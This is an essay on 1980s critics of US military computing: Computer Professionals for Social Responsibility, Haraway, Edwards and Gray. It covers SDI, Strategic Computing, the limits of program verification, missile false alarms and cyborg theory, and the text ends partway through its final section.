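# Chris Hables Gray and the critics of military computing: Haraway, Edwards and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

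## Who were these critics, and how were they connected?

In the 1980s and 1990s, some American computer scientists and humanities scholars criticised the US military's growing use of computers and artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and argued from their own expertise that nobody should trust such machines with grave decisions. The best-known scholars came from one small doctoral programme at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Donna Haraway taught feminist theory. Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, and Chris Hables Gray, who writes about war and technology, took their doctorates there. These scholars asked how military computing changed politics, war and people's idea of the human. Gray and Edwards drew on the computer scientists' work and on each other's, but the critics had fewer formal ties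 than grouping them together might suggest.

### The two programmes of 1983

Two programmes drew most of the criticism. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", which would have used weapons in space and very large software to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. In October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan to build AI for military use. *Strategic Computing* put the cost of the first five years at about 600 million dollars, with annual spending rising from 50 million in the 1984 budget year to 150 million in 1986.

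DARPA wanted three demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself, a "pilot's associate" to help with the cockpit workload, and a battle-management system for a naval aircraft carrier group. It chose them partly because each would be hard enough to "pull" progress in machine vision, speech or planning out of the laboratories. Much of the plan relied on expert systems, which are programs that encode a human specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of rules, and reason from it. Companies would build the applications from university research, and companies and universities would work together on most of the new computer designs.

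DARPA justified the effort with a story about a radar. In a recent conflict, one side was tracking aircraft with a computer-controlled radar of a type the other side also owned. The opposing pilots began approaching in groups of four and splitting off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it into the machine. Engineers had to recreate the problem at home, write new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could cope with situations their designers had not foreseen, but CPSR's members thought no one could rely on a computer to do that.

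In its Strategic Computing plan, DARPA looked forward to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attack missions as well as reconnaissance. Its extreme case was missile defence, where events would move so fast that people would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. The critics therefore had good reason to treat Strategic Computing and SDI together, although they were separate programmes.

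### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

CPSR is older than either programme. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces CPSR's first decade through archives and interviews with seven of its main figures. The group began in 1981 as a mailing list at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, for people worried about nuclear war. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, so he knew military computing first-hand. Researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford University joined the discussions. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. In early 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened offices and started a newsletter.

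Military money dominated American computer science at the time. A job at PARC was a known way to do advanced computing without pressure to apply to DARPA for funds, and its management neither supported nor threatened the activists. Members elsewhere had more to lose. Finn and DuPont report that some of them lost opportunities because the field depended on the military, and that one major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

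CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation founded in the 1960s that opposed nuclear war. Like that organisation, it had chapters. CPSR's chapters chose their own projects, while its office in Palo Alto set the national agenda. Its members also followed the doctors in speaking on a public question as professionals, drawing on their training. As a non-profit, CPSR worked mainly through education and could not lobby for particular bills.

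Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, was CPSR's first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. In their 1982 general statement, the members deplored the use of their skills for weapons that added less to security than to "our common peril". CPSR already had members and a cause when Reagan and DARPA announced their plans in 1983, and it soon opposed both plans. It peaked at about 3,100 members in 21 chapters in 1988–89 and dissolved in 2013.

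### The scholars at Santa Cruz

Haraway, Edwards and Gray were connected through the History of Consciousness programme at Santa Cruz, one of the first interdisciplinary graduate programmes in the United States, which admitted only doctoral students. Haraway joined in 1980, in what was probably the country's first post in feminist theory. She had a degree in zoology and a Yale doctorate that combined biology with philosophy and the history of science. Johns Hopkins University, where she was teaching, turned her down for promotion in the same month that Santa Cruz hired her. In Haraway and Reti's *Edges and Ecotones* (2007), an oral history, she recalls that both universities made their decisions because her work did not look like the history of science as the profession knew it. A department that hired her for that reason could also accept students who wanted to study weapons as part of culture.

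Haraway published her "Manifesto for Cyborgs" in the journal *Socialist Review* in 1985, and a later version appeared in a book of her essays as *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991). It is a work of socialist and feminist theory whose central figure, the cyborg, is a hybrid of machine and organism. Haraway calls cyborgs "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism". She also puts US spending on command, control, communications and intelligence, the work for which armed forces most needed computers, at 84 billion dollars in the 1984 defence budget.

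According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Edwards studied language and mind at Wesleyan University and took his doctorate in History of Consciousness in 1988. Before finishing it, he had already begun to write about military computing. He asked in *The Nation* in February 1985 whether "intelligent weapons" were feasible, and that October he helped organise a conference at Santa Cruz on the history, politics and epistemology of Strategic Computing. His book *The Closed World* (1996) is about the Cold War habit of seeing the globe as one bounded system that computers could monitor and control. He later studied the computer models used in climate science.

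According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Chris Hables Gray*, Gray graduated from Stanford in 1975 but did not receive his doctorate in History of Consciousness until 1991, for a dissertation titled "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors: The U.S. Military 1940–1990 and Postmodern War". "Postmodern war" is his name for war since 1945 and the title of his 1997 book. He also edited *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995) and has since taught at Santa Cruz as a lecturer.

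Haraway was in the same department as Edwards and Gray and may well have supervised both, but neither Edwards' CV nor the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Gray names a supervisor. Her influence on their writing is easier to establish, since both cite her.

### Gray's article of 1988

Gray described his relation to the other critics most fully in "The Strategic Computing Program at four years", a nine-page article he published in the journal *AI & Society* in 1988, three years before he finished his doctorate.

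Gray started from the premise that Strategic Computing made up only a small part of military AI. This is a correction to the critics as much as to DARPA. Strategic Computing was easy to attack because it had a name, a published plan and a budget, but stopping it would have left most military uses of AI in place. Gray therefore used the programme to raise larger questions. He asked what part universities and industry were playing in developing high-technology war, and how its weapons affected political and military policy. He also thought that advanced military computing bore on philosophical problems, including the future of war and how human beings define themselves.

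CPSR's circle shared the concern with universities. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had written about the group's aims in 1982, produced a report on Strategic Computing research and the universities in 1987, which Gray cites. Human self-definition is much closer to what Haraway was writing about, and is an unexpected topic in a review of a defence research programme.

The reference list bears out this double descent. Among its thirty-two works are several by CPSR's leaders and allies:

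- the critique of Strategic Computing that Ornstein and colleagues published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984;
- Smith's "Limits of Correctness in Computers" (1985);
- an article of 1985 on the software of strategic defence by the software engineer David Parnas;
- two pieces by Winograd.

Gray cites two works from Santa Cruz, Haraway's manifesto and Edwards' essay "Border Wars", which is on the science and politics of AI. He also cites DARPA's own reports, sociologists of the military, and the French theorists Michel Foucault and Paul Virilio. These citations are good evidence of what he had read and found useful, but they don't show that he worked with any of these people, just as citing DARPA's reports doesn't show that he worked with DARPA.

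Edwards had already used his title "Border Wars" for a talk in August 1984, before Haraway's manifesto came out and called the relation between organism and machine a "border war." The shared phrase therefore doesn't show that he borrowed it from her essay. Either could have taken it from the other in conversation, or both from somewhere else.

### Shared books, meetings and memberships

Edwards published an early version of his "closed world" argument in the same 1988 volume of *AI & Society* as Gray's article. He then revised it for Levidow and Robins' *Cyborg Worlds* (1989), a British collection on the "military information society" that also included Gray's essay "The Cyborg Soldier". The publisher lists seven essays and an introduction, so two of the seven essays came from the same doctoral programme in California.

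By the mid-1990s Edwards was citing Gray in turn. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), Edwards argues that computers gave the military new capabilities and new forms of authority, and so reinforced closed-world politics. In support he cites his own forthcoming book and a 1991 work by Gray, evidently the dissertation. He cites Haraway in the same chapter for the idea of the cyborg. In *There Will Be War!* (1994), an essay on military science fiction, Gray thanks a Santa Cruz research group on the cultural study of science and technology and refers readers to two of Haraway's books on science and gender. By then these critics formed a scholarly circle whose members shared a campus and kept up with one another's work.

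Edwards is the strongest link between that circle and CPSR. In 1987 he contributed a history of computers in weapons systems to *Computers in Battle*, a book that Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, edited with David Bellin. The contribution doesn't show that he joined CPSR. His 2017 CV lists no membership, but this proves little because CPSR no longer existed by then. The 1995 chapter is perhaps stronger evidence that he was not an early member. In it, Edwards dates CPSR's founding to 1984 and presents it as a response to SDI and Strategic Computing, which an early member would probably have known to be wrong.

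The evidence connecting Gray to CPSR is even weaker. His subject would have suited CPSR's series of symposia, Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing (DIAC), but the 1988 article cites only two of his own talks, both from 1987, and neither was given there. He gave one to the Society for Social Studies of Science in Massachusetts and the other at Stanford, to the student branch of Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons. His documented tie to CPSR is that he read and cited its leading members.

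Haraway's political sympathies lay with a different kind of organisation from CPSR. In the manifesto she praises the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. She admired it for holding together "witches, engineers, elders, perverts, Christians, mothers, and Leninists". Of these groups, CPSR had room mainly for the engineers, because it was bound by non-profit rules and appealed to professional expertise.

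## What did CPSR argue, and has the argument held?

CPSR's main argument was that no computer should make decisions with devastating consequences, because nobody can trust a computer to act properly in situations its designers did not foresee. Some of the evidence its members gave in the 1980s is now badly out of date, but their argument about the difference between what designers write down and what happens in the world has held up better.

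### From faster wars to automated decisions

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman made this reliability argument in an assessment of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted the assessment from *Communications of the ACM*. They objected to automated decision-making in critical military situations, not to AI research or to military projects as such.

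The three critics began by arguing that a miscalculation in war could now do vast damage before anyone corrected it, because weapons had become more powerful, planning was further removed from execution, and events moved faster. They then restated in plain English DARPA's case for better military computers. As battles get faster, commanders have to rely more on computers, but existing computers can't handle the uncertainty, so commanders have to fall back on people. People can't cope with the complexity without computers, so the armed forces must need new and more powerful ones.

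Ornstein, Smith and Suchman rejected this last step, because they did not think AI would cure the weakness of existing machines. Any computer system, however complex, responds appropriately only within a limited range of situations. They contrasted this with a friend following directions to your house. You don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because your friend will know what to do about them. People draw on an enormous store of experience, and nobody can say in advance which piece of it they will need, so common sense is very hard to write down as rules for an expert system. They wrote that current expert systems lacked the common sense of even a small child, so unforeseen events were liable to make them behave strangely. DARPA itself was describing war as less and less predictable.

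Missile-warning systems already had a version of this problem. Their designers deliberately made them oversensitive, and they regularly raised false alarms, including one caused by a moonrise and another by a flock of geese. So far, people with judgement and common sense had always had enough time to step in. Letting a computer decide in seconds would remove both the human judgement and the time to use it. In an earlier version of the critique, which Finn and DuPont quote, the same three authors therefore opposed using AI for decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

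They also worried about what policymakers believed. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials conceded that a space-based laser might have to fire so quickly that a computer would make the decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that Cooper shouldn't be running the programme.

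The assessment in Computers and People suggested that in some circumstances there was no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans". This went further than claiming that people are better than machines.

### The moonrise and the limits of proof

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, gives the system's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent. The officers who conferred about the warning didn't believe it. International tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. A first attempt to override the error failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

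In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) used this case to explain a general problem to a congress of doctors campaigning against nuclear war. The Pentagon was spending millions of dollars on program verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct. Smith said such a proof would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith distinguishes between the world, the model, the specification and the program. The world is where the system acts. Designers can't put all of it into a computer, so they choose a model, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest. The specification states, in the model's terms, what the system should do, and the program sets out how to do it, step by step. A proof of correctness establishes that the program logically implies the specification. Both are written in terms of the same model, so the proof doesn't test how well that model fits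 the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency".

Even a trivial program can go wrong this way. Suppose the specification for a factoring program requires it to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification left out something the programmer wanted. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 rules out that answer but still allows −1 and −14.

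A programmer who leaves something out of a specification for arithmetic notices and tries again. Outside mathematics, there is no obvious end to what a specification might omit. Smith imagined a buyer specifying a refrigerator by temperature, power, price and volume, who would hardly think to add that it must not fling out projectiles at high speed. At Thule, the designers left the moon out of their model. The program worked as the model required, so a proof of correctness could have succeeded without preventing the false warning. Simulated attacks have the same weakness, because the people who build the simulation also work from a model and can leave out the same things.

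Smith thought people usually trust software because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and he hoped SDI would never get that kind of trial. He applied his argument to people too, since all reasoning uses partial models. He was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds to annihilate Europe as about a machine doing it, and suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

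### The false alert of June 1980

Borning's account of a later alarm shows what human judgement involved. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. About 100 B-52 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

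Duty officers at three command posts conferred. NORAD, the command that ran the warning system, had no sign of an attack. The displays elsewhere followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post. The officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The false alarm recurred three days later because NORAD had left the equipment unchanged while it looked for the fault. A chip had failed in a computer that relayed messages. To test the lines, the system constantly sent dummy messages in the same form as real warnings, but with zero as the number of missiles. The chip replaced the zeros with random digits.

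This is good evidence for keeping people in the process and allowing them several minutes, but weaker evidence that computers fail in ways nobody can foresee. Chips are known to fail, and the designers had left out the standard error checks for such messages. People could also cause false alarms. In November 1979 an operator had mistakenly fed a simulated attack into the live warning system, and ten fighters took off.

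Borning thought the United States had not come close to launching its missiles on either occasion. He worried instead about a false alert during a crisis, when officers would be less ready to blame the computer. A policy of launching missiles on warning alone, before any enemy warhead had exploded, would also leave them less time to find out whether the alert was false.

### Parnas against SDI

David Parnas, a software engineer, reached a similar conclusion about SDI by a different route. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the Pentagon on SDI's battle-management computing and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) insisted that his reasons were not political. He had not previously objected to defence work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. Finn and DuPont record that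 he did not share all of CPSR's objections, but CPSR gladly sold copies of his essays.

Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In most traditional products, a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output, so careful analysis can rule out surprises. Software has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity. It becomes dependable largely by trial and error, as users run into faults and programmers correct them.

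He argued that programmers could not go through that process for SDI. They had no specification they could trust, because the software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy would choose and might change on the day of battle. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war. Nor could they repair it in use, because a missile attack would be over too soon. For other military systems, programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and some had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

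He expected little help from AI. The rules human experts gave tended to be inconsistent and incomplete, and for some of SDI's tasks there were no experts to ask. He did not expect proofs of correctness to solve the problem either, because the ones he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof was meaningless without a trustworthy specification.

Parnas' argument against buying SDI applies even if a person decides whether to fire its weapons. According to a CPSR member's account of a debate at Stanford in December 1985, published in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), he thought there was probably enough time for people to make that decision. He worried that the United States could never trust the software and so would keep its offensive missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the defence worked.

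### What the defenders answered

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the critics were lending scientific authority to a political cause. In a letter dated 31 July 1985, with the addressee's name blank, McCarthy (1985) accused them of "speaking beyond their competence". In *Computing for SDI*, a draft from three days earlier, McCarthy (1985) named "Parnas and CPSR" as the people he meant. The charge is hard to sustain against Parnas, whose competence was in roughly this kind of software. But McCarthy had a point about overstatement. Parnas had introduced his essays as explaining why many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and nothing in computer science proved that. The essays mostly support the narrower claim that nobody could know whether the system would work.

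McCarthy's best evidence was the telephone network. A Pentagon study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions. AT&T's switching software had 50 million lines and, by his account, worked well from the moment the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it in "battle". He proposed computer-checked proofs of parts of the SDI program and simulated battles more stressful than a real attack.

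The comparison with the telephone network is an answer to the objection that SDI's software was simply too big. It is much weaker evidence that the software could cope with an enemy. Telephone callers don't disguise their calls to defeat the exchange, and the company could learn from every day's traffic. The network's record of reliability was also in dispute. In the Arms-Discussion Digest, Barry Shein of Boston University passed on a Bell engineer's stories of failures that cut off thousands of calls at once but went almost unnoticed because callers just dialled again.

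The defenders' better answer was to change the design. At MIT in 1985, Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum debated Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, and CPSR's Boston chapter filmed the debate. Bowyer summarises it in *Video Review*. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications they can't know in advance. Seitz replied that feasibility depended heavily on the architecture, and sketched a hierarchical one. Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an asset.

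At Stanford that December, Richard Lipton of Princeton took this idea furthest. He agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the existing design and proposed removing central battle management. Each weapons platform would have its own sensors, computers and software, perhaps from a different supplier, so engineers could test each one separately and one could fail without bringing down the others. Parnas answered that the platforms would still form a system and would have to share information to deal with such a hard problem. He also doubted that failures in different layers of the defence would be independent.

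Lipton's design protects better against ordinary bugs. It helps less with omissions like the moon, since several suppliers can all forget the same thing, and testing a single platform can't reveal what decoys the enemy will use. The dispute was never tested in practice because, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, nobody ever built SDI.

A decade later, Ladkin (1996) replied to Smith's more philosophical claims in *Limiting Program Verification*, objecting that Smith had treated a problem with some systems as a problem with all of them. If the requirement is purely mathematical, as with a program that calculates greatest common divisors, the specification can state exactly what the user wants. Programmers can then prove that the program does it, provided that the hardware works. Ladkin also denied that leaving things out always distorts. "My jacket is red" can be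 true without mentioning the pockets. Ladkin further argued that if people could never compare a model with the world directly, they could not know that it was a model of anything.

These corrections are fair, and Smith had already partly conceded the one about mathematics, but they leave the military argument largely intact. Ladkin agreed that requirements are the weak point, and counted missile warning among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that a system will do what its users intend.

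### Technical or moral objections?

CPSR members disagreed about whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or only because it would not work. Finn and DuPont found that Suchman often led discussions of this question. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computers.

His approach let computer scientists make arguments that other peace campaigners could not, and work with people who did not share their politics. Parnas could hardly have been such a useful ally to an organisation that demanded opposition to defence work in general.

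The disadvantage is that an objection to unreliable machines weakens as the machines improve. Someone who objects only because computers make mistakes has to look at the results again every few years, which is unnecessary for someone who thinks it wrong to delegate a decision to kill, however well the computer performs. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman did not rely wholly on mistakes, since they ended their assessment by asserting that the arms race was a "profoundly human political problem", but they spent most of their pages on what computers could not do.

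### The argument against present-day AI

The comparison with a small child no longer holds. Current AI models can readily say what to do about a flat tyre or a fallen tree, and nobody had to write a rule for each. The critics were right about expert systems. But if they thought the difficulty of codifying common sense would keep machines from acquiring it, they were wrong, because models have learned a great deal of it from examples.

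A model that copes well with everyday surprises may still fail in a nuclear crisis. Parnas' point about testing applies to it as much as to ordinary software, because nobody can test it under the conditions it is meant for. But the officers at the warning screens have never faced a real missile attack either. Good answers about flat tyres don't show whether the model would be more dependable than a tired officer with three minutes to read a radar display, which is the comparison that matters for CPSR's argument.

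Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, and Parnas distrusted long proofs that only their author had read. Neither objection has much force today, because AI systems write long formal proofs and proof-checking software such as Lean verifies every step. If engineers can state exactly what a component must do, they can have far more confidence in it than either man expected.

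But a checked proof shows only that P implies S. If the specification for the Thule radar had left out the moon, Lean would have accepted the proof and the alarm would have sounded. AI may well also help find such omissions, since a good model would probably mention the moon if asked what else might reflect a radar signal. That makes omissions rarer, but it doesn't establish that the list of possible reflectors is complete, especially when an enemy is trying to add to it.

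Better machines could also weaken the case for one of the two remedies in CPSR's writings but not the other. Leaving the decision to officers makes sense only while they judge better than the computer in the time they have. Smith's proposal to slow the weapons down doesn't depend on who judges better. Extra minutes let either the officers or the computer check the warning against another source, as the officers did in June 1980 when they found that NORAD's own screens showed no attack.

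## What did Gray share with Haraway and Edwards, and where did they differ?

CPSR's argument compares the officer with the computer, while Haraway, Edwards and Gray were more interested in what happens when the two work as one. All three wrote about this joining of people and machines as the "cyborg" and traced it largely to the armed forces, but they disagreed about what could come of it. Haraway thought feminists could turn the cyborg against the militarism that had produced it. Edwards mainly showed how computers, and the idea of the mind as a computer, supported American power. Gray feared that cyborg soldiers would help keep war going, and hoped peace activists and scientists would help end it.

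### Haraway's three boundaries

Haraway's cyborg is a hybrid that exists in fact as well as in fiction. Her manifesto starts from three boundaries that she thought had broken down by the late twentieth century.

The first boundary separates humans from animals. People had pointed to language, tool use, social behaviour or the mind as uniquely human, but Haraway thought none of these convincingly settled the matter any longer. The second separates organisms from machines. Older machines did not move or design themselves, so the difference was plain, but newer ones had blurred it. "Our machines are disturbingly lively," she wrote, "and we ourselves frighteningly inert." The third, which she treated as part of the second, separates the physical from the non-physical. Microelectronic devices are everywhere, but so small that people hardly notice them.

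Haraway's example of the third is the cruise missile, which miniaturisation had made possible and which trucks could carry around Europe. She thought such machines were as hard to see politically as physically. She credited the women camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England with opposing the missiles more effectively than the older labour movement, whose members needed defence jobs.

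Haraway admits that the cyborg is an illegitimate child of militarism, but adds that such offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". Her own life was an example. She writes that she, an Irish Catholic girl, could take a doctorate in biology because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had frightened the United States into changing its science education. The government wanted this education to produce loyal technocrats, but it also produced many dissidents.

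Haraway also disagreed with many of her fellow American feminists and socialists, who opposed high technology by appealing to nature and the body. She replied that nothing about being female naturally binds women together, and that white feminists who assumed otherwise had kept an "embarrassed silence about race". Because a cyborg has no natural state to return to, people who think of themselves as cyborgs have to choose their allies. She calls this kind of politics affinity, in contrast to identity.

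Haraway sees two possible cyborg worlds. In one, a "grid of control" covers the planet, and SDI is its final expression. In the other, people are no longer afraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She wants her readers to keep both in mind.

### Edwards' closed world

Edwards' closed world is close to Haraway's grid of control. He took the term from a critic of Shakespeare, who used it for plays set inside a walled city or a castle, typically under siege. In Edwards' account, American leaders after 1945 saw the whole globe as a stage of this kind, fought over by capitalism and communism and managed by the United States. He uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, machines and practices that supported this view. Computers ran much of the equipment and also stood for an ideal of total oversight.

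His best example is Operation Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at nearly a billion dollars a year. Aircrews scattered sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, the supply route for communist forces in South Vietnam. When a sensor picked up engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, a white "worm" moved across a map on a screen in Thailand. Computers worked out its course and guided jets to the right square of the map. The computers could even release the bombs, usually within five minutes of the first signal.

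The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. According to a 1971 Senate report, it had claimed far more trucks for the previous year alone than the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with decoys, and in 1972 they attacked inside South Vietnam with tanks and artillery. The United States also lost three to four hundred aircraft in the operation, which turned 13,000 civilians into refugees.

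Edwards links this history to that of what he calls cyborg discourse, which treats computers as minds and human minds as information processors. He traces some of its roots to the Second World War, when researchers studied gunners and radio operators as components of anti-aircraft weapons and communications systems. Psychologists later developed theories of thought and language that applied equally to brains and machines. Edwards concludes that ideas about the mind are partly political constructs.

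In *The Closed World*, Edwards traces the ambition for computerised control back to SAGE, the air-defence system of the 1950s. He therefore reads SDI and Strategic Computing as the culmination of old aims.

The continuity from SAGE to SDI is convincing, because in both cases the armed forces wanted computers to watch a very large space and direct its defence. The argument about the mind is harder to assess, because a theory's origin in work on gunners doesn't show that it is false or that it still serves the armed forces. Haraway's remark that offspring can be unfaithful to their origins applies to theories too.

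### Gray's postmodern war

Gray's 1998 essay *The Crisis of InfoWar*, which restates part of his book, starts from a paradox. From the 1500s to 1945, states developed an industrial and scientific way of fighting aimed at effective total war. Nuclear weapons then made total war so destructive that nobody could survive fighting it at its highest level.

Gray notes that many retired soldiers concluded that war was obsolete. Armed forces looked for ways to "save" war, and each time they trusted information to do it. The US military tried game theory and crisis management for nuclear weapons, then the electronic battlefield in Vietnam, then AI weapons and SDI. In the 1990s it turned to "InfoWar", the idea that armies could win by attacking and protecting information.

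Gray treats the combination of person and machine as the basic unit of postmodern war. Mediamatic's *Postmodern War* (1998), a notice of his book, describes such war as resting "above all on cyborg weapons systems". Gray had found the same idea in military planning and science fiction. In his 1994 essay on the subject, he describes a 1985 Air Force conference for writers and futurists. Susan Shwartz, one of the writers there, objected to an experiment in which researchers had put a computer chip in a dog's brain as a step towards doing the same to pilots. An F-15 pilot at the conference was also furious about the experiment, but the others called only Shwartz squeamish.

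In *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War* (Gray, 2003), the category had grown to include pilots, people who operate weapons remotely, fighting soldiers and sailors, and "info-cyborgs" such as clerks. This stretches the idea a long way, because a pilot with a chip in his brain and a clerk with a computer on his desk are both joined to machines in some sense but raise different moral questions.

Reviewers were hard on Gray's book. The Publishers Weekly review *Postmodern War* (1997) praised the book's history of planning and management in the US military, but warned that its style would shut out most readers. In *Reading :: Postmodern War*, Spinuzzi (2010), who thought the book had come out of a dissertation directed by Haraway, complained that rage had made Gray careless. For example, Gray quotes the owner of the New England Patriots, a football team, to show that Americans think of their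 weapons as male. Spinuzzi also thought Gray's dismissal of threats from poorer countries was outdated, since the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had built a network that spread nuclear technology. But he thought several of Gray's claims had lasted well, including that war was becoming "cyborgian" and that wars can only be won politically.

The second of those claims is much older than 1945, so it is unclear how much of postmodern war is new. Even writers who use the term don't agree on what is postmodern about it. The nuclear paradox is a real break, but it mostly concerns war between nuclear powers. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988 with trenches and massed infantry, as armies had in the First World War. Gray allows for this by saying that the crisis has also brought back older forms of war. That makes his theory hard to test, because both computerised and old-fashioned wars count in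 its favour.

### Does the cyborg offer any freedom?

Haraway's answer is yes, if people take responsibility for what they are joined to. Edwards' main example is less hopeful. During the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf showed television audiences videos taken by laser-guided bombs as they fell on Baghdad. Edwards thought viewers briefly became cyborgs, and that this made them spectators who felt the thrill of the weapon's power and their own powerlessness at once.

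Gray adopted some of Haraway's philosophy, including her distrust of neat oppositions such as natural and artificial. In *The Cyborg Handbook*, he and his co-editors proposed a "cyborg epistemology", which adds "prosthesis" to the old sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. This seems to mean that people keep attaching new parts to what they know without ever completing it. But the cyborgs Gray wrote about most were soldiers. A machine that is connected to a soldier usually also connects him to a superior officer, so it may let him do more without giving him more freedom.

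Eurozine's *Cyborg soldiers and militarised masculinities* makes a feminist version of this objection. It accepts that the cyborg can expose ideas of gender as human inventions, but warns that it may still express a wish for "total masculinist control". In that case, the military cyborg is a stronger man who doesn't threaten the old gender order.

The critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay went further and asked why a cyborg should want to work for everyone's benefit at all, since Haraway had rejected nature, religion and any fixed human essence as foundations for politics. *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1998) reviews one of Haraway's later books but returns to the manifesto at length. He also objected to the manifesto's ending, where Haraway says everyone has been injured and compares people to salamanders regrowing lost limbs. He asked what could have been injured if there was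 never an original whole.

The salamander objection is weak, since people can be hurt without ever having been perfect. The other objection is fair, because the manifesto's concern for equality comes from Haraway's socialism and feminism, which she announces in her first sentence. Her cyborg may help people who already hold those aims find allies, but it gives a general no reason to change his mind. Csicsery-Ronay's remedy was more room for spirituality. That doesn't seem necessary, because many people oppose nuclear weapons on secular grounds.

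### Who could resist?

Haraway's proposals were more practical than her style might suggest. She wanted feminists to support a union of women office workers and to take an interest in Silicon Valley, where many technical workers did not want military jobs. In her notes to the manifesto, she calls CPSR and a similar group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, "promising organizations". So she saw a place for the professionals' kind of protest, although her own was more theatrical.

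In May 1987 Haraway joined a women's demonstration at the nuclear test site in Nevada. The protesters had asked permission to be there from the Western Shoshone, whose land the government had taken for the site. When the police arrested them for trespassing, the protesters replied that the police were the trespassers. Haraway's group called itself the Surrogate Others and crawled out of a large model of a desert worm, in solidarity with the animals that lived in the ground where the bombs were tested. This is probably the clearest example of what she meant by affinity, because the group's members had chosen one another and deliberately included animals.

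Edwards wrote more about how resistance failed. The Nuclear Freeze movement campaigned for a halt to nuclear weapons, and he thought SDI had taken its momentum by offering the public a shield. The public liked the idea even though most scientists thought it unworkable. He saw CPSR as a sign that computer experts had become politically organised, but by his own account expert opinion had not made SDI unpopular.

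Gray hoped for more from experts. In *Postmodern War* (1997), he devotes a chapter to "the remaking of scientists and soldiers", and according to the publisher's description, peace activists and socially responsible scientists have the task of countering the military's assumptions. Publishers Weekly likened his conclusion, that people could undo war by changing how they talk and act, to the 1960s slogan "give peace a chance". But in his 1998 essay he mocked activists who thought "a few virtual sit-ins" would make peace inevitable, and said the "War Movement" was still much stronger than the peace movement.

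That is a little harsh, since scientists can withhold work that weapons programmes need. But one scientist's refusal matters only if nobody else will do the work, and the critics offered little evidence that enough people would refuse.

Gray worked with CPSR's experts himself. His paper on the Aegis naval weapon system appeared in the volume for 1990 of CPSR's symposium series, DIAC, and he co-edited the organisation's newsletter in spring 2001. These ties to CPSR are much firmer than the citations in his 1988 article.

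### Do computers deliver control?

None of the three thought that computers would give armed forces the control they wanted. Haraway saw a wish to translate the whole world into a single code, so that nothing could resist command, and she wanted feminists to disrupt that code with "noise". Edwards had the best evidence, from Igloo White. He showed that a system could fail on the battlefield and still succeed in Washington, where people saw the impressive screens and statistics.

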